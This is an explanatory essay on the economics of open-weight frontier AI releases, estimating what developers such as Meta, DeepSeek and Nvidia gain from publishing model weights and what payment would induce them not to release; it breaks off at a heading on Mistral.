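# What firms and states gain from releasing frontier AI weights openly, and how to estimate it

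## What has to be estimated: the least an actor would accept not to release

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and change it. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France and Meta in the United States have released capable models this way. Anthropic and other leading American developers sell access to their best models and keep the parameters private. When the analyst firm RedMonk published *How to Think About Open Weight Models* in 2026, 51% of the 96 models it was tracking were open in some fashion. Some governments encourage the practice. According to RedMonk, China treats open-weight models as a route to leadership in AI by 2030 and subsidizes the companies that make them.

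Releases of frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time, cause the most concern. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) lists the main worries, which are that users can remove a model's safeguards and that the developer can no longer see what anyone does with it. A regulator, a foreign government or a private fund that wanted to prevent such a release could forbid it, if it had the power, or offer something in exchange. An offer has to leave the developer or the state at least as well off as release would. The smallest such offer depends on what release is worth to that actor and what the actor would do if it did not release.

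### What a release hands over

A trained model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which together determine the model's output for any input. Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion weights.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, study it, share it and modify it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A hospital that runs the model itself, for example, can keep patient records on its own premises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, lists minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking as uses for which people adapt open models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running the model on two Apple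 desktop computers. Other models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 with its 2.8 trillion parameters, are too big for that. Most people who want to use Kimi K3 will rent it from a company that runs it. Any company with enough chips can offer this service, which significantly affects the developer's income.

API access is the usual commercial alternative to releasing weights. The customer's program sends a request to a server, which returns the model's answer, and the weights stay on the server. The developer sets the price, sees the traffic, and can refuse a customer or repair or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights has none of these powers over other people's copies.

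People often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers publish the weights without the training data or training code. A fully open release includes all of these and places no restrictions on use. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that an organization that wants to rebuild a model with a different mix of data, or try a different architecture, needs materials the developer may never have released. A developer can therefore release a model's weights and still withhold much of the knowledge of how to make the next one.

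Nobody can undo a release. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep them or post them elsewhere. Meta faced this problem when the weights of its first Llama model leaked in March 2023, and it at first fought to get them taken down, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Tse and colleagues stress that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. The developer can still keep its next model closed, so each release commits it only for that model.

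### The courses a developer can take

Developers have many options between full secrecy and full openness, and large developers have chosen different ones from one model to the next.

A developer can publish the weights on the day it announces the model, as Meta did with Llama 2, or sell access first and publish later. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its paid API on October 23, 2026, and promised the weights by November 4 in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release the day after that deadline. For those twelve days or so, Moonshot could sell the model without competition from other hosts. RedMonk puts the usual delay at 10 to 14 days for Chinese models and often a hundred or more for American ones, when the weights appear at all. It thinks developers once delayed mainly for safety reviews and now do so mainly for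 commercial reasons.

A licence can also limit who may use released weights for free. Meta released Muse Spark Open under what it calls "limited commercial terms", which let many developers, though by implication not all, use the model free of charge. Such terms let a company give a model to small users and still bargain with large ones. It is unclear how well they would hold up in court, because the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights.

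Another option is for a firm to open only its less capable models. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard permissive software licence, but placed commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. Similarly, Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta opened Muse Spark Open and kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

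Finally, a developer can keep its weights closed. Alibaba did this in November 2026 with its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, although it had released the weights of earlier flagships. Access costs $1.50 per million input tokens (word fragments), according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026).

### The minimum acceptable payment

Suppose an agreement would bar an actor from releasing a certain model. The least the actor would take to sign it is

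minimum acceptable payment = V(release) − V(best permitted alternative)

where V is the total value of a course of action to the actor itself, with later profits and non-financial aims included. "Permitted" refers to the agreement. Of all the courses it leaves open, the actor will fall back on whichever suits it best.

This quantity is easy to confuse with the gross gain and the net gain from releasing, both of which are relative to staying closed. The gross gain is everything the actor gets from releasing, before costs. The net gain is the gross gain minus the costs of release, above all the sales of access the actor loses once others can run the model. An invented firm shows how the three quantities differ, with all figures in millions of dollars.

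| Course | Gross gain | Cost to the firm | Net gain over staying closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the flagship model | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Release only a smaller model | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Stay closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agreement bars every release, the firm's fallback is to stay closed, and it needs a payment of at least 30. If the agreement bars only the flagship, the firm can release the smaller model instead and needs only 5, a twentieth of the gross gain. Since the firm can always stay closed, the minimum payment can never exceed the net gain, and a better fallback lowers it.

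If the flagship's release cost the firm 110 in lost sales instead of 70, the firm's net gain would be −10, and so would the minimum payment it would accept under a ban on all releases. A negative figure means that the firm would keep the model closed without payment, so a buyer who paid it would get nothing for the money. Such a firm has an obvious motive to talk as though it were about to release the model, which is one reason to want an estimate that does not depend on what the firm says.

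Once a model exists, the cost of training it doesn't affect the least its developer would accept not to release it, because the developer has spent that money either way. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." That is a reasonable way to plan a business, and training costs can matter if the agreement covers models that nobody has trained yet. A developer that could not release might then train something cheaper, or nothing, and the money saved would make not releasing more valuable to it and lower the payment it would need.

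The least a firm would accept also depends on how long the agreement lasts, because release is irreversible. Suppose a firm thinks release is equally likely to gain it 60 or lose it 40, and expects to know which in six months. Releasing now is worth 10 on average. Waiting reduces the possible gain from 60 to 40, because rivals will have caught up somewhat, but it lets the firm release only if the news is good. Waiting is therefore worth half of 40, or 20, and the firm would accept a six-month pause without payment. It would want at least 20 to accept a permanent ban, which also rules out the later release. These results depend on how fast the model loses value. If waiting cut the possible gain to 15, it would be worth only 7.5, and the firm would want to be paid even for the pause.

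The subtraction is the same for a state, but the values are harder to express in a common unit. A government may want open weights for independence from foreign suppliers or for standing abroad, and it may be offered a trade concession or access to chips in return for not releasing them. There is still a minimum offer it would accept.

### Private gain and public benefit

V counts only what the deciding actor gets or cares about. Most of the benefits that advocates of open weights cite go to others. Tse and colleagues group these benefits under outside scrutiny of models, easier research, wider adoption, and a broader spread of power over the technology. They may be excellent reasons for the public to want a release, but they raise a company's asking price only as far as the company profits from them or cares about them. A government counts more of them, since gains to its own citizens and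 industries may count in full, while gains to foreigners probably count mostly as influence. Harm from misuse also falls largely on others, so it hardly affects the seller's asking price, though it should affect what a buyer is willing to pay.

Open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, shows how far apart the two sides can be. Economists usually value a product at price times quantity, but here the price is zero, so Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated the cost of replacing the software instead. *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2024) describes their method. They measured use from records of the components inside commercial software and from scans of nearly nine million websites. For each package they counted the lines of code, estimated the hours needed to write it from scratch, and priced those hours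 at wages from around the world. Rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost about $4.2 billion (range $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion). If every firm had to write its own copy of each package it uses, the cost would be $8.8 trillion (range $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion).

The second figure is about two thousand times the first because it counts the same code again for every firm that uses it. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that firms would never each write the code for themselves. Without the free version, some company would write the package once and sell it to the rest, and in an appendix Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou put the value in that case at only $177 million. The objection seems right about what firms would really spend. It also shows how much such estimates depend on what is assumed to happen without the free product.

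These figures all estimate what users would otherwise have to spend, or what somebody would have to spend on their behalf. None measures what the people who gave the code away received for it, so for the question of payment it hardly matters which figure is best. Users could gain $8.8 trillion while the people who gave the code away gained almost nothing.

Open-weight models show a similar gap, on a smaller scale. Nagle and Yue followed use from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models. According to MIT Sloan, closed models accounted for close to 80% of the tokens and nearly 96% of the revenue. Some of the remaining revenue went to the companies hosting the open models, which need not be the ones that trained them. A study of the same months, cited in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), put the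 value of shifting more use to open models at around $25 billion a year. Most of this would go to customers as lower bills, largely at the expense of firms that sell closed models. Usage has since shifted sharply, and by July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American laboratories had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, but more use does not by itself mean more income for whoever published the weights.

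What the releaser does capture has to be pieced together from four kinds of evidence:

- Stated reasons are what executives and officials say they hope to gain, as Meta's did for Llama; they identify the possible gains and seldom put a number on them.
- Accounts and prices show what a developer earns around its free models and what it charges for closed ones, but they miss any gain that never passes through a market.
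- Statistical models infer the value of openness from many releases at once, as when Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated that its immediate benefits cover less than half of its immediate costs, so that developers must be counting on later ones.
- Revealed preference works back from what an actor chose and gave up: Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max with no known payment for doing so, which suggests that its minimum acceptable payment for that model was zero or less.

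## Making rivals' models cheaper: Meta's case for Llama

Meta earns almost all of its revenue from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps. It spent billions of dollars on its Llama models and then let companies as large as Goldman Sachs and AT&T use them for free. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Abhishek Nagaraj, who teaches at Berkeley's business school, calling this "the big puzzle" and hard to justify on economic grounds alone. The usual answer is that a company can profit from giving a product away if doing so makes its other products more valuable or weakens a company it depends on.

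### Why a cheap complement helps

The idea is ordinary price theory. Its best-known statement for the software business is *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay by the programmer and entrepreneur Joel Spolsky on his blog, Joel on Software. Two products are complements when people tend to buy them together, as they do flights to Miami and hotel rooms there. When flights get cheaper, more people travel and hotels can charge more, so hotel owners want flights to be as cheap as possible. Prices stay lowest when many sellers offer the same product and none can charge much above cost. Commoditizing a complement means bringing its market to that state.

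Microsoft sold more operating systems by helping to make personal computers cheaper. When it licensed an operating system to IBM, it deliberately kept the licence non-exclusive so it could sell the same system to the hundreds of firms copying IBM's machine. Competition among those firms pushed down the price of computers, so more people bought them, and every computer needed an operating system. Microsoft profited because nobody else could easily supply one. If operating systems had been as interchangeable as the computers, competition would have passed the gain on to customers.

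Spolsky also describes firms that got this wrong. Sun Microsystems made its money from hardware, but it developed Java, which lets the same program run on any machine and so made Sun's computers easier to replace. Netscape gave away its web browser in order to sell server software, but the server business did poorly and a later owner dropped it. Spolsky admits that Netscape's managers may have had no such plan and just gone along with their programmers, so a free release is not necessarily evidence of a strategy.

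So the firm has to profit from something else that others cannot easily copy, and the cheap product has to help that business. It may raise demand, as cheap computers did for Microsoft, or weaken a supplier's power over the firm, as Android did for Google. According to *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI* (Gee, 2026), the iPhone put Apple between Google and people searching on their phones, and Google had to pay Apple to remain the default search engine. Google responded by giving phone makers a free operating system, so that no single company would control access to mobile users. The protection was only partial, since Google still paid Apple about $20 billion for the default position in 2022, according to evidence in the US government's antitrust case.

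Both effects can go into one rough formula:

yearly gain ≈ (extra units sold × profit per unit) + (price avoided × units bought)

The "price avoided" is what a supplier would have charged the firm without the release, minus what the firm pays given the release.

For Meta the first term is hard to estimate. Nobody pays to use Instagram, so cheaper models cannot raise demand for it the way cheaper flights raise demand for hotels. Cheaper models might give people more to look at, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, told investors in 2024 that he expected AI-generated posts to become a new category of content. But it is unclear how much more time people would spend in the apps as a result, and cheap models also help other companies build products that compete for that time. Most of Meta's stated case concerns the second term.

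### What Meta's leaders argued

The debate inside Meta in 2023 seems to have been mainly about Meta's own progress, not rivals' prices. After the first Llama leaked, outside developers wrote to Zuckerberg and other executives asking for an open release, which the company's leaders discussed in weekly calls. Goldman reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, who ran its research group, wanted to publish Llama 2 widely. They thought outside work would improve the model faster and at lower cost, helping Meta catch up.

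Other executives worried about legal trouble if someone used the model for hacking. Meta had already withdrawn Galactica, a chatbot trained on scientific texts, in November 2022 after three days of criticism for invented papers and dangerous answers. Another objection was that customers who got used to a free product might never pay for it. Zuckerberg heard all sides and decided to release the model. The objection about payment was a good one, since three years later Meta was planning paid versions of its models.

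Patrick Wendell, a cofounder of the data company Databricks, described the release as commoditization. He told Goldman that Zuckerberg did not want one or two companies to control access to AI, and that giving the technology away was a way to prevent that. As an outsider, Wendell was inferring Zuckerberg's reasons, and Databricks, which offers Llama to its customers, benefits from free models. Still, his explanation fits what Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*.

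In that essay, Zuckerberg first argues that releasing Llama openly helps Meta avoid depending on a rival's platform. Apple's rules and fees had long limited what Meta could offer on phones, and he did not want a rival's closed AI platform to do the same. Meta could get much of this protection just by owning a good model, even without releasing the weights.

Zuckerberg wanted to publish Llama as well because he thought it had to become an industry standard. If Meta were the only user, he argued, outsiders would not build tools for Llama or tune their chips to run it, and it would be displaced, as the closed versions of the Unix operating system largely were by the freely available Linux. Meta would benefit by having a model that stayed good enough for it never to need a rival's.

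He also thought that Meta gave up little by publishing, because AI development was so competitive that any one model would be only slightly ahead of the next best. Such a small lead probably limits the gain too. If other developers have models almost as good, and some of them publish, one more free model changes the market price very little. Meta did take care over which competitors it helped. The Llama 2 licence restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which kept the model from the rivals best placed to use it against Meta.

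Meta also argued that, unlike OpenAI, it was not in the business of selling access to models, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue. This was broadly true at the time, although Meta took a share of revenue from some companies hosting Llama.

Finally, Zuckerberg pointed to earlier projects such as the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published its server and data center designs. Suppliers standardized on them, and by his account Meta saved billions of dollars. Meta benefited because it buys servers in huge numbers and larger production runs made them cheaper. It does not buy Llama from anyone, so the comparison holds only for things Meta does buy or would otherwise have to make, such as chips and software that run Llama efficiently.

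Zuckerberg returned to the subject in August 2026, after a period in which Meta had favoured closed models. He published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, on the day Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of small open-weight models that run on a laptop. In it he asks who will have access to AI that surpasses human abilities, and warns against leaving it to a few institutions. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports his argument that most other laboratories build for companies and governments, so their success would shift power away from individuals. This is mainly a claim about public benefit, which counts as a gain to Meta only to the extent that Zuckerberg, who controls the company, cares about it or Meta profits from being known for it.

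Competition with China is a much larger part of the new argument. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) reports that Zuckerberg opposed restricting foreign open models and wanted the government to remove hurdles for American ones. Nolan suggests that openness gives Meta a political argument for official support. The technology newsletter Platformer observed that the proposals closely match Meta's commercial interests. For instance, faster approval of data centers might help Meta start renting out computing power. Such favours could be worth a great deal to Meta, but an estimate should count only how much publishing weights changes Meta's chance of getting them, since it would probably lobby for data centers either way.

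The essay also defends distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Meta made Muse Glimmer this way from its own larger model. If the law lets anyone train on a rival's outputs, closed developers will find it harder to keep a lead. That serves the same purpose as publishing weights and costs Meta less, though Meta's own closed models would be equally exposed.

One of the 2024 arguments no longer fits, because Meta now plans to charge for some access to its AI. Axios's *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* describes plans for free or affordable access, with an auction setting the price of computing power for users of the paid versions. Open release could therefore reduce Meta's sales, so it costs the company more than it did in 2024.

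### What release adds to having the model

By late 2024, Llama ran Meta's assistant in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, its text tools for advertisers, and part of the software in its Ray-Ban glasses. These uses alone may have justified the cost of training, but Meta didn't need to release the weights for any of them. An estimate of the gain from release should therefore count only the difference that outside use made.

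Zuckerberg estimated one such difference in an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars or more on AI, and would save billions if outsiders worked out how to run the models 10% more cheaply. If running the models cost a hypothetical $10 billion a year, the saving would be $1 billion a year.

That figure assumes Meta would have found none of these savings without publishing. But Meta employs many engineers to cut the same bill. Outsiders also build tools that work for many models, such as vLLM, a free program that many hosting companies use to run open models. An improvement made to vLLM for DeepSeek's model may well help Meta run Llama. Suppose that, of the ten percentage points saved, Meta's staff would have found four on their own and three would have come from tools made for other developers' open models. Release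 then accounts for the remaining three, or $300 million a year. If Meta would have found those three a year later anyway, the total gain from release is one year's savings, or $300 million.

Meta could replace these guesses with records. Its engineers know which outside improvements they adopted and when, and could estimate how much each saved and how long it would have taken to build internally. Outsiders can see the public code but not Meta's costs, so they can only give a wide range for the savings.

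Protection against a dominant supplier is harder to value because Meta benefits only if its own models fall too far behind to use. Suppose the chance of this is 20% in a given year, and that a dominant seller would then charge Meta $4 billion for access to a good model, while competing sellers would charge $1 billion. On these assumptions, competition is worth 20% of the $3 billion difference, or $600 million a year. Release's contribution to this value depends on how much it raises the chance of competition. If publishing Llama raised that chance by 50 percentage points, it would be worth $300 million a year, and if by 10 points, $60 million.

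The larger effect may have been plausible in 2024, when Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman that more than 90% of the open models in use were based on Llama. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have since published strong models, so a free alternative to closed models would exist even if Meta published nothing.

If an agreement to stop releasing weights bound only Meta, other developers would continue to publish theirs, and Meta would keep most of its protection at no cost. An agreement that bound everyone could cost Meta the full $600 million in the example, unless closed sellers competed hard enough to keep prices down. Meta might therefore ask for several times as much to join a general agreement as to stop on its own.

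### What happened to prices

Meta's case also assumes that free weights bring prices down. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, offer some of the best evidence on this. Their five months of OpenRouter data cover each model's daily token use and the price each host charged. They took the lowest price for each model and matched it to the model's scores on public tests of ability. By their estimates, OpenRouter handled only around 1% of the market, and the data leave out chatbot subscriptions, fine-tuned models and models that people run on their own machines.

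Weighted by use, the average price was $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. Open models were 87% cheaper, and closed ones cost about eight times as much. Eastwood's summary of the study for MIT Sloan, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, reverses the comparison and says closed models cost "87% more", which would put them at about $0.43. The sixfold gap in the paper's abstract comes from a separate comparison, in which open models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones.

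Competition between hosts explains much of the difference. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five listed providers offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and could partly reflect hosts choosing small models that are cheap to run.

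These figures show that publishing a model makes that model cheap, but not that it makes rivals' models cheaper, as Meta's case requires. Nagle and Yue think open models probably hold down the prices of closed ones, but they do not estimate by how much, and prices within each family of models hardly moved during the five months. Most customers also stayed with closed models, which kept nearly all of the revenue. In one week of September, closed models from the ten largest developers brought in $4.2 million through OpenRouter, compared with $142,000 for open ones.

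Worse performance accounts for only part of this. Comparing models with similar prices and test scores, Nagle and Yue found that open ones still got 63% to 88% less use. Possible reasons include the work of adapting software to a new model, trust in a known supplier, and qualities that the tests don't measure. Software is hard to commoditize when even small differences make people reluctant to switch. In 2002, for example, Spolsky kept using his old browser because he was used to one of its keyboard shortcuts, although the alternative was free and had every feature he wanted.

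Closed developers now have less time to profit from a lead. Nagle and Yue measured how long the best open model took to match the best closed one on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The average was 27 weeks in the first half of 2024, 17 in the second half, and 13 in the first half of 2025. The real delay may be longer because, as Gee points out, some developers train their models to score well on such tests.

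Use has since shifted towards open models, which had 69.1% of the classified tokens on OpenRouter in a recent count in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. Closed developers therefore probably face more pressure now than the 2025 figures suggest. Meta may account for little of that pressure, since Chinese companies published most of the strongest open models of 2025.

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more users of open models would have paid if those models had not existed. Switching to the cheapest closed model of equal ability would have cost them an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion per year. This saving went to customers and came from all developers' open models combined. The estimate excludes any discounts that closed developers gave because of open competition.

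A researcher could estimate that discount by comparing the prices of closed models before and after an open model of similar ability appeared, using closed models without such a competitor as a control. Meta's direct saving would be the percentage price cut times what it would otherwise have spent on other companies' models. If open competition lowered prices by 20% and Meta would otherwise have spent $200 million, it would save $40 million.

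### Where a rival's lost profit goes

A company that releases a model openly may gain much less than its rivals lose, though people often judge a release by the damage it does to other companies. If a free model forces a closed developer to cut its prices and the developer's profit falls by $1 billion, most of that money stays with the developer's customers. The company that released the free model gets a share only if it is one of those customers, or if they spend part of their savings on something it sells.

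Meta may also benefit from having a weaker competitor. OpenAI's ChatGPT competes with Meta's assistant for people's time, and OpenAI might improve ChatGPT more slowly if it made less profit. Meta's gain is the advertising profit it would otherwise have lost to ChatGPT. That could be much more or much less than $1 billion, so a fall in OpenAI's profit is a poor guide to Meta's gain.

The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 shows how much more other companies can lose from a release than the releaser gains. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, on January 20, 2025. A week later, shares of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell about 17% in one day, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value. It was the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock market history at the time. None of this money went to DeepSeek. Its parent, a hedge fund,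 could have profited from the fall only by betting against Nvidia's shares beforehand.

The fall in Nvidia's shares reflected several pieces of news at once, including how well R1 performed and how little computing power DeepSeek said it had needed. It therefore doesn't measure the effect of publishing the weights. A closed R1 at the same low price might have caused a similar panic. Investors also changed their minds, and by the summer the shares had passed their old high.

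Models are a complement of chips, so a cheaper model can raise chip sales, but the effect depends on why the model is cheaper. If competition removes the developer's markup, each answer still takes as much computing as before, and any growth in use sells more chips. If the model is cheaper because it needs half the computing, use has to more than double before chip sales rise. When a cheap model hurt Nvidia in January 2025, many investors apparently doubted that use would grow enough.

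Nvidia itself has now committed $26 billion to training and publishing open models, according to Gee, who explains this as a way to stop closed developers from keeping money that customers could spend on chips. This cannot be the whole explanation, because closed developers spend much of their revenue on chips too. Nvidia probably also wants many separate customers, because a few very large ones could bargain for lower prices or design their own chips, as Google has done, while a small firm running an open model can do neither.

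The $26 billion figure is second-hand, and a better guide to the scale of Nvidia's plans than to its yearly spending. If Nvidia keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar of chip sales, it needs roughly $37 billion in extra sales to recover the money. But training large models also helps a chip maker test and improve its hardware. If Nvidia would have spent a quarter of the money for that purpose anyway, publishing the models has to bring in only about $28 billion in extra sales. An agreement that barred Nvidia only from publishing its own models would cost it less than these figures suggest, because it could still sell nearly as many chips by paying other developers to publish theirs.

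## Revenue earned with free weights and revenue given up

Nvidia can fund free models from chip sales, and Meta can fund them from advertising. DeepSeek and Mistral sell little besides AI, so they need income from models that anyone can download. Both have earned some, though they might have earned part of it with closed models too. They also lose sales to other companies that run the same weights.

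### What is left to sell

Most customers can do little with model weights alone. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* lists what a buyer needs to turn them into a working service: AI chips, machine-learning staff, a way to test the model, and monitoring. Buyers who have all this are an important but small part of the market, and the rest have to pay someone to run the model.

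Companies other than the developer can sell access to an open model. Sixteen companies hosted DeepSeek-V3 in 2025, much as Amazon's cloud business sells services built around open-source software that Amazon does not own. A developer can therefore lose many sales to other hosts even if very few customers download the weights themselves.

Competition from these hosts also pushes the developer's own price towards the cost of computing. Suppose most hosts spend $0.50 to process a million tokens. They have no training costs to recover, so they can profit by charging $0.60, and a developer with the same running costs can't charge $2 for long. But if the developer's engineers can run the model for $0.20, it can match the hosts' price and keep $0.40 per million tokens, compared with their $0.10. Some customers may also pay a little extra to buy from the developer, or to get a new version on the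 day it's released.

An API is only one of the things an open-weight developer can sell, and the competition differs from one to the next.

| What the customer pays for | What limits the price |
|---|---|
| The developer's own API | Any host with enough chips can run the same weights |
| Installation and support on the customer's machines | Consultants, cloud companies and the customer's own engineers can do much of the work |
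| A version trained on the customer's data | Other firms can fine-tune the same weights |
| A licence for commercial use | Other developers' models are free for the same use |
| A more capable closed model | Only other developers' models compete with it |

A developer can charge for a licence or a closed model because it has withheld usage rights or weights. A developer that gives away small models and charges for a large one uses the small ones partly as advertising. Its income from the large model counts towards the gain from release only if the customer came because of a free model.

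Leisten's *Open (?) AI* (2025) formally analyzes the choice between closed and open models. As Jamison and Yu summarize it, a developer with a closed model sells access to the model and its applications, while a developer with an open model gives it away and earns money from a complementary service, such as hosting or partnerships with large companies. Release can be more profitable if the service is profitable enough and outsiders build enough on the free model to increase demand for the service.

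A hypothetical example shows how the two conditions work together. A closed model has 1,000 customers, each worth $100,000 in profit a year, for a total of $100 million. With open weights, 10,000 companies use the model, but only a fifth of them buy services from its developer, at a profit of $40,000 each. The total is then $80 million, less than the closed model earns. If outside applications raise the number of users to 15,000, the developer has 3,000 paying customers and earns $120 million, so release is more profitable. But if competing hosts also halve the profit per customer, the total falls to $60 million. The developer therefore needs some advantage in providing the services, as Microsoft had with its operating system.

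### DeepSeek's income

At the end of February 2025 DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of what its models cost to run. In one day it had processed 608 billion tokens of input and 168 billion of output. If every user had paid R1's API prices, this traffic would have brought in $562,027. DeepSeek had used about 1,800 chips, and at an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each, they cost about $87,000. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* repeats the "cost-profit margin" of 545% that DeepSeek worked out from these figures. It is the profit divided by the cost:

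($562,027 − $87,072) ÷ $87,072 ≈ 5.45

Companies more often state profit as a share of revenue, which here would be about 85%.

The $562,027 was a theoretical figure, although ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes it as money that the API earned. DeepSeek warned that its real revenue was much lower because its website and app were free, its V3 model was cheaper than R1, and API customers paid less at night. The cost figure left out research, training and staff.

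At the theoretical rate, DeepSeek would have earned $205 million in a year. Its revenue for the first seven months of 2026 was about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million), according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. That was roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, which implies that it earned about $7 million that year, or some 3% of the theoretical sum. Traffic will have changed over the year, so free use and discounts may not explain the whole gap, but most of the people using DeepSeek's servers were probably paying nothing.

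DeepSeek's 2026 accounts look healthier. 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026), which relays more of The Information's reporting, puts its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) at 82.9% on API sales and 44.6% overall. The cost of running the free chatbot probably explains much of the difference. DeepSeek still made a net loss of about 715 million yuan ($106 million) in the first seven months of the year. It also spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion), more than twenty times its revenue, on renting servers and buying chips and other equipment.

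An API margin of 82.9% is surprising if other hosts push prices down to cost. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek's costs are lower than theirs because its engineers have found ways to serve the model with fewer chips. Much of the margin would then come from good engineering, and DeepSeek would have it with closed weights too.

In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its prices. A million output tokens from its flagship, V4-Pro, went from $0.87 to $3.96 at busy times and $1.98 at others, according to 张 in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*. DeepSeek's annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue scaled up to a year) grew from less than $500 million to $1 billion in the few months to September. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* attributes the growth partly to the price rise. Since V4-Pro output now costs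 more than twice as much even at quiet times, use may hardly have grown. But revenue would not have doubled if customers had left for cheaper hosts in large numbers. These are early figures, and hosts may take more of the business once customers have had time to move.

Moonshot charges far more than DeepSeek for an open model. Output from its Kimi K3 costs $15 per million tokens, compared with $25 for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5. Kimi K3 is so large that relatively few companies can host it, which may protect Moonshot's price. Open weights alone do not explain DeepSeek's low prices. As recently as the spring, DeepSeek chose to make a 75% discount on V4-Pro permanent.

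Minutes of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors leaked in late July 2026. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told them that business customers were DeepSeek's largest source of revenue. DeepSeek publishes its models under the MIT licence, which lets companies run them on their own machines for free, so ChinaTalk concludes that these customers must be paying for the API. Liang apparently suggested that business revenue could reach hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, and that with enough growth DeepSeek might soon make a profit. He was trying to raise money at the time, and ChinaTalk calls the figure hypothetical, but it is compatible with the revenue that The Information reported in September. Liang showed little interest in consumers. DeepSeek had considered closing its consumer products the year before, but kept them because their users were so loyal.

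Releasing the weights probably brought in some of the paying customers. When R1 came out, many Chinese companies and government bodies connected DeepSeek's models to their internal systems. In ChinaTalk's view, much of this was a fad, but some of the companies stayed. But R1 was also cheap and very capable, so a closed R1 at the same price would have attracted some of them too.

Suppose DeepSeek has annual revenue of $1 billion and keeps $800 million after direct costs. Releasing the weights earns it $320 million a year if 40% of that $800 million comes from customers it would not have won with a closed model, or $80 million if the share is 10%. DeepSeek could narrow the range by asking its largest customers whether they tried the free weights before they started paying, and what they would have bought if the weights had not been released.

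### What investors paid for

DeepSeek has raised far more from investors than it has earned from customers. In June 2026 it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, in its first funding round to include outside investors. About 20 billion yuan came from Liang himself, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Most investors had to accept a five-year lock-up and no voting rights, with an exception on voting for a Chinese state fund.

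ChinaTalk reports that Liang was so angry about the leaked minutes that he paused the next round. But by late October DeepSeek had completed a $15 billion round and was preparing for a possible stock market listing in early 2027, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Company records from November show a wider group of investors, including Tencent, the battery maker CATL and China Mobile. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* puts the company's value after this second round at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion).

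None of this money is revenue, because the investors received shares in return. They valued the company at about 90 times its annualized revenue, so they must expect much larger profits later. Before the June round, Liang had told them that he planned to keep publishing open models and cared more about research than short-term profit. Openness evidently did not deter them, but they may not have paid more because of it. If they did, an estimate should count either the higher share price or the later profits that justify it, because counting both would count the same money twice.

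### Whether open models bring Mistral its customers

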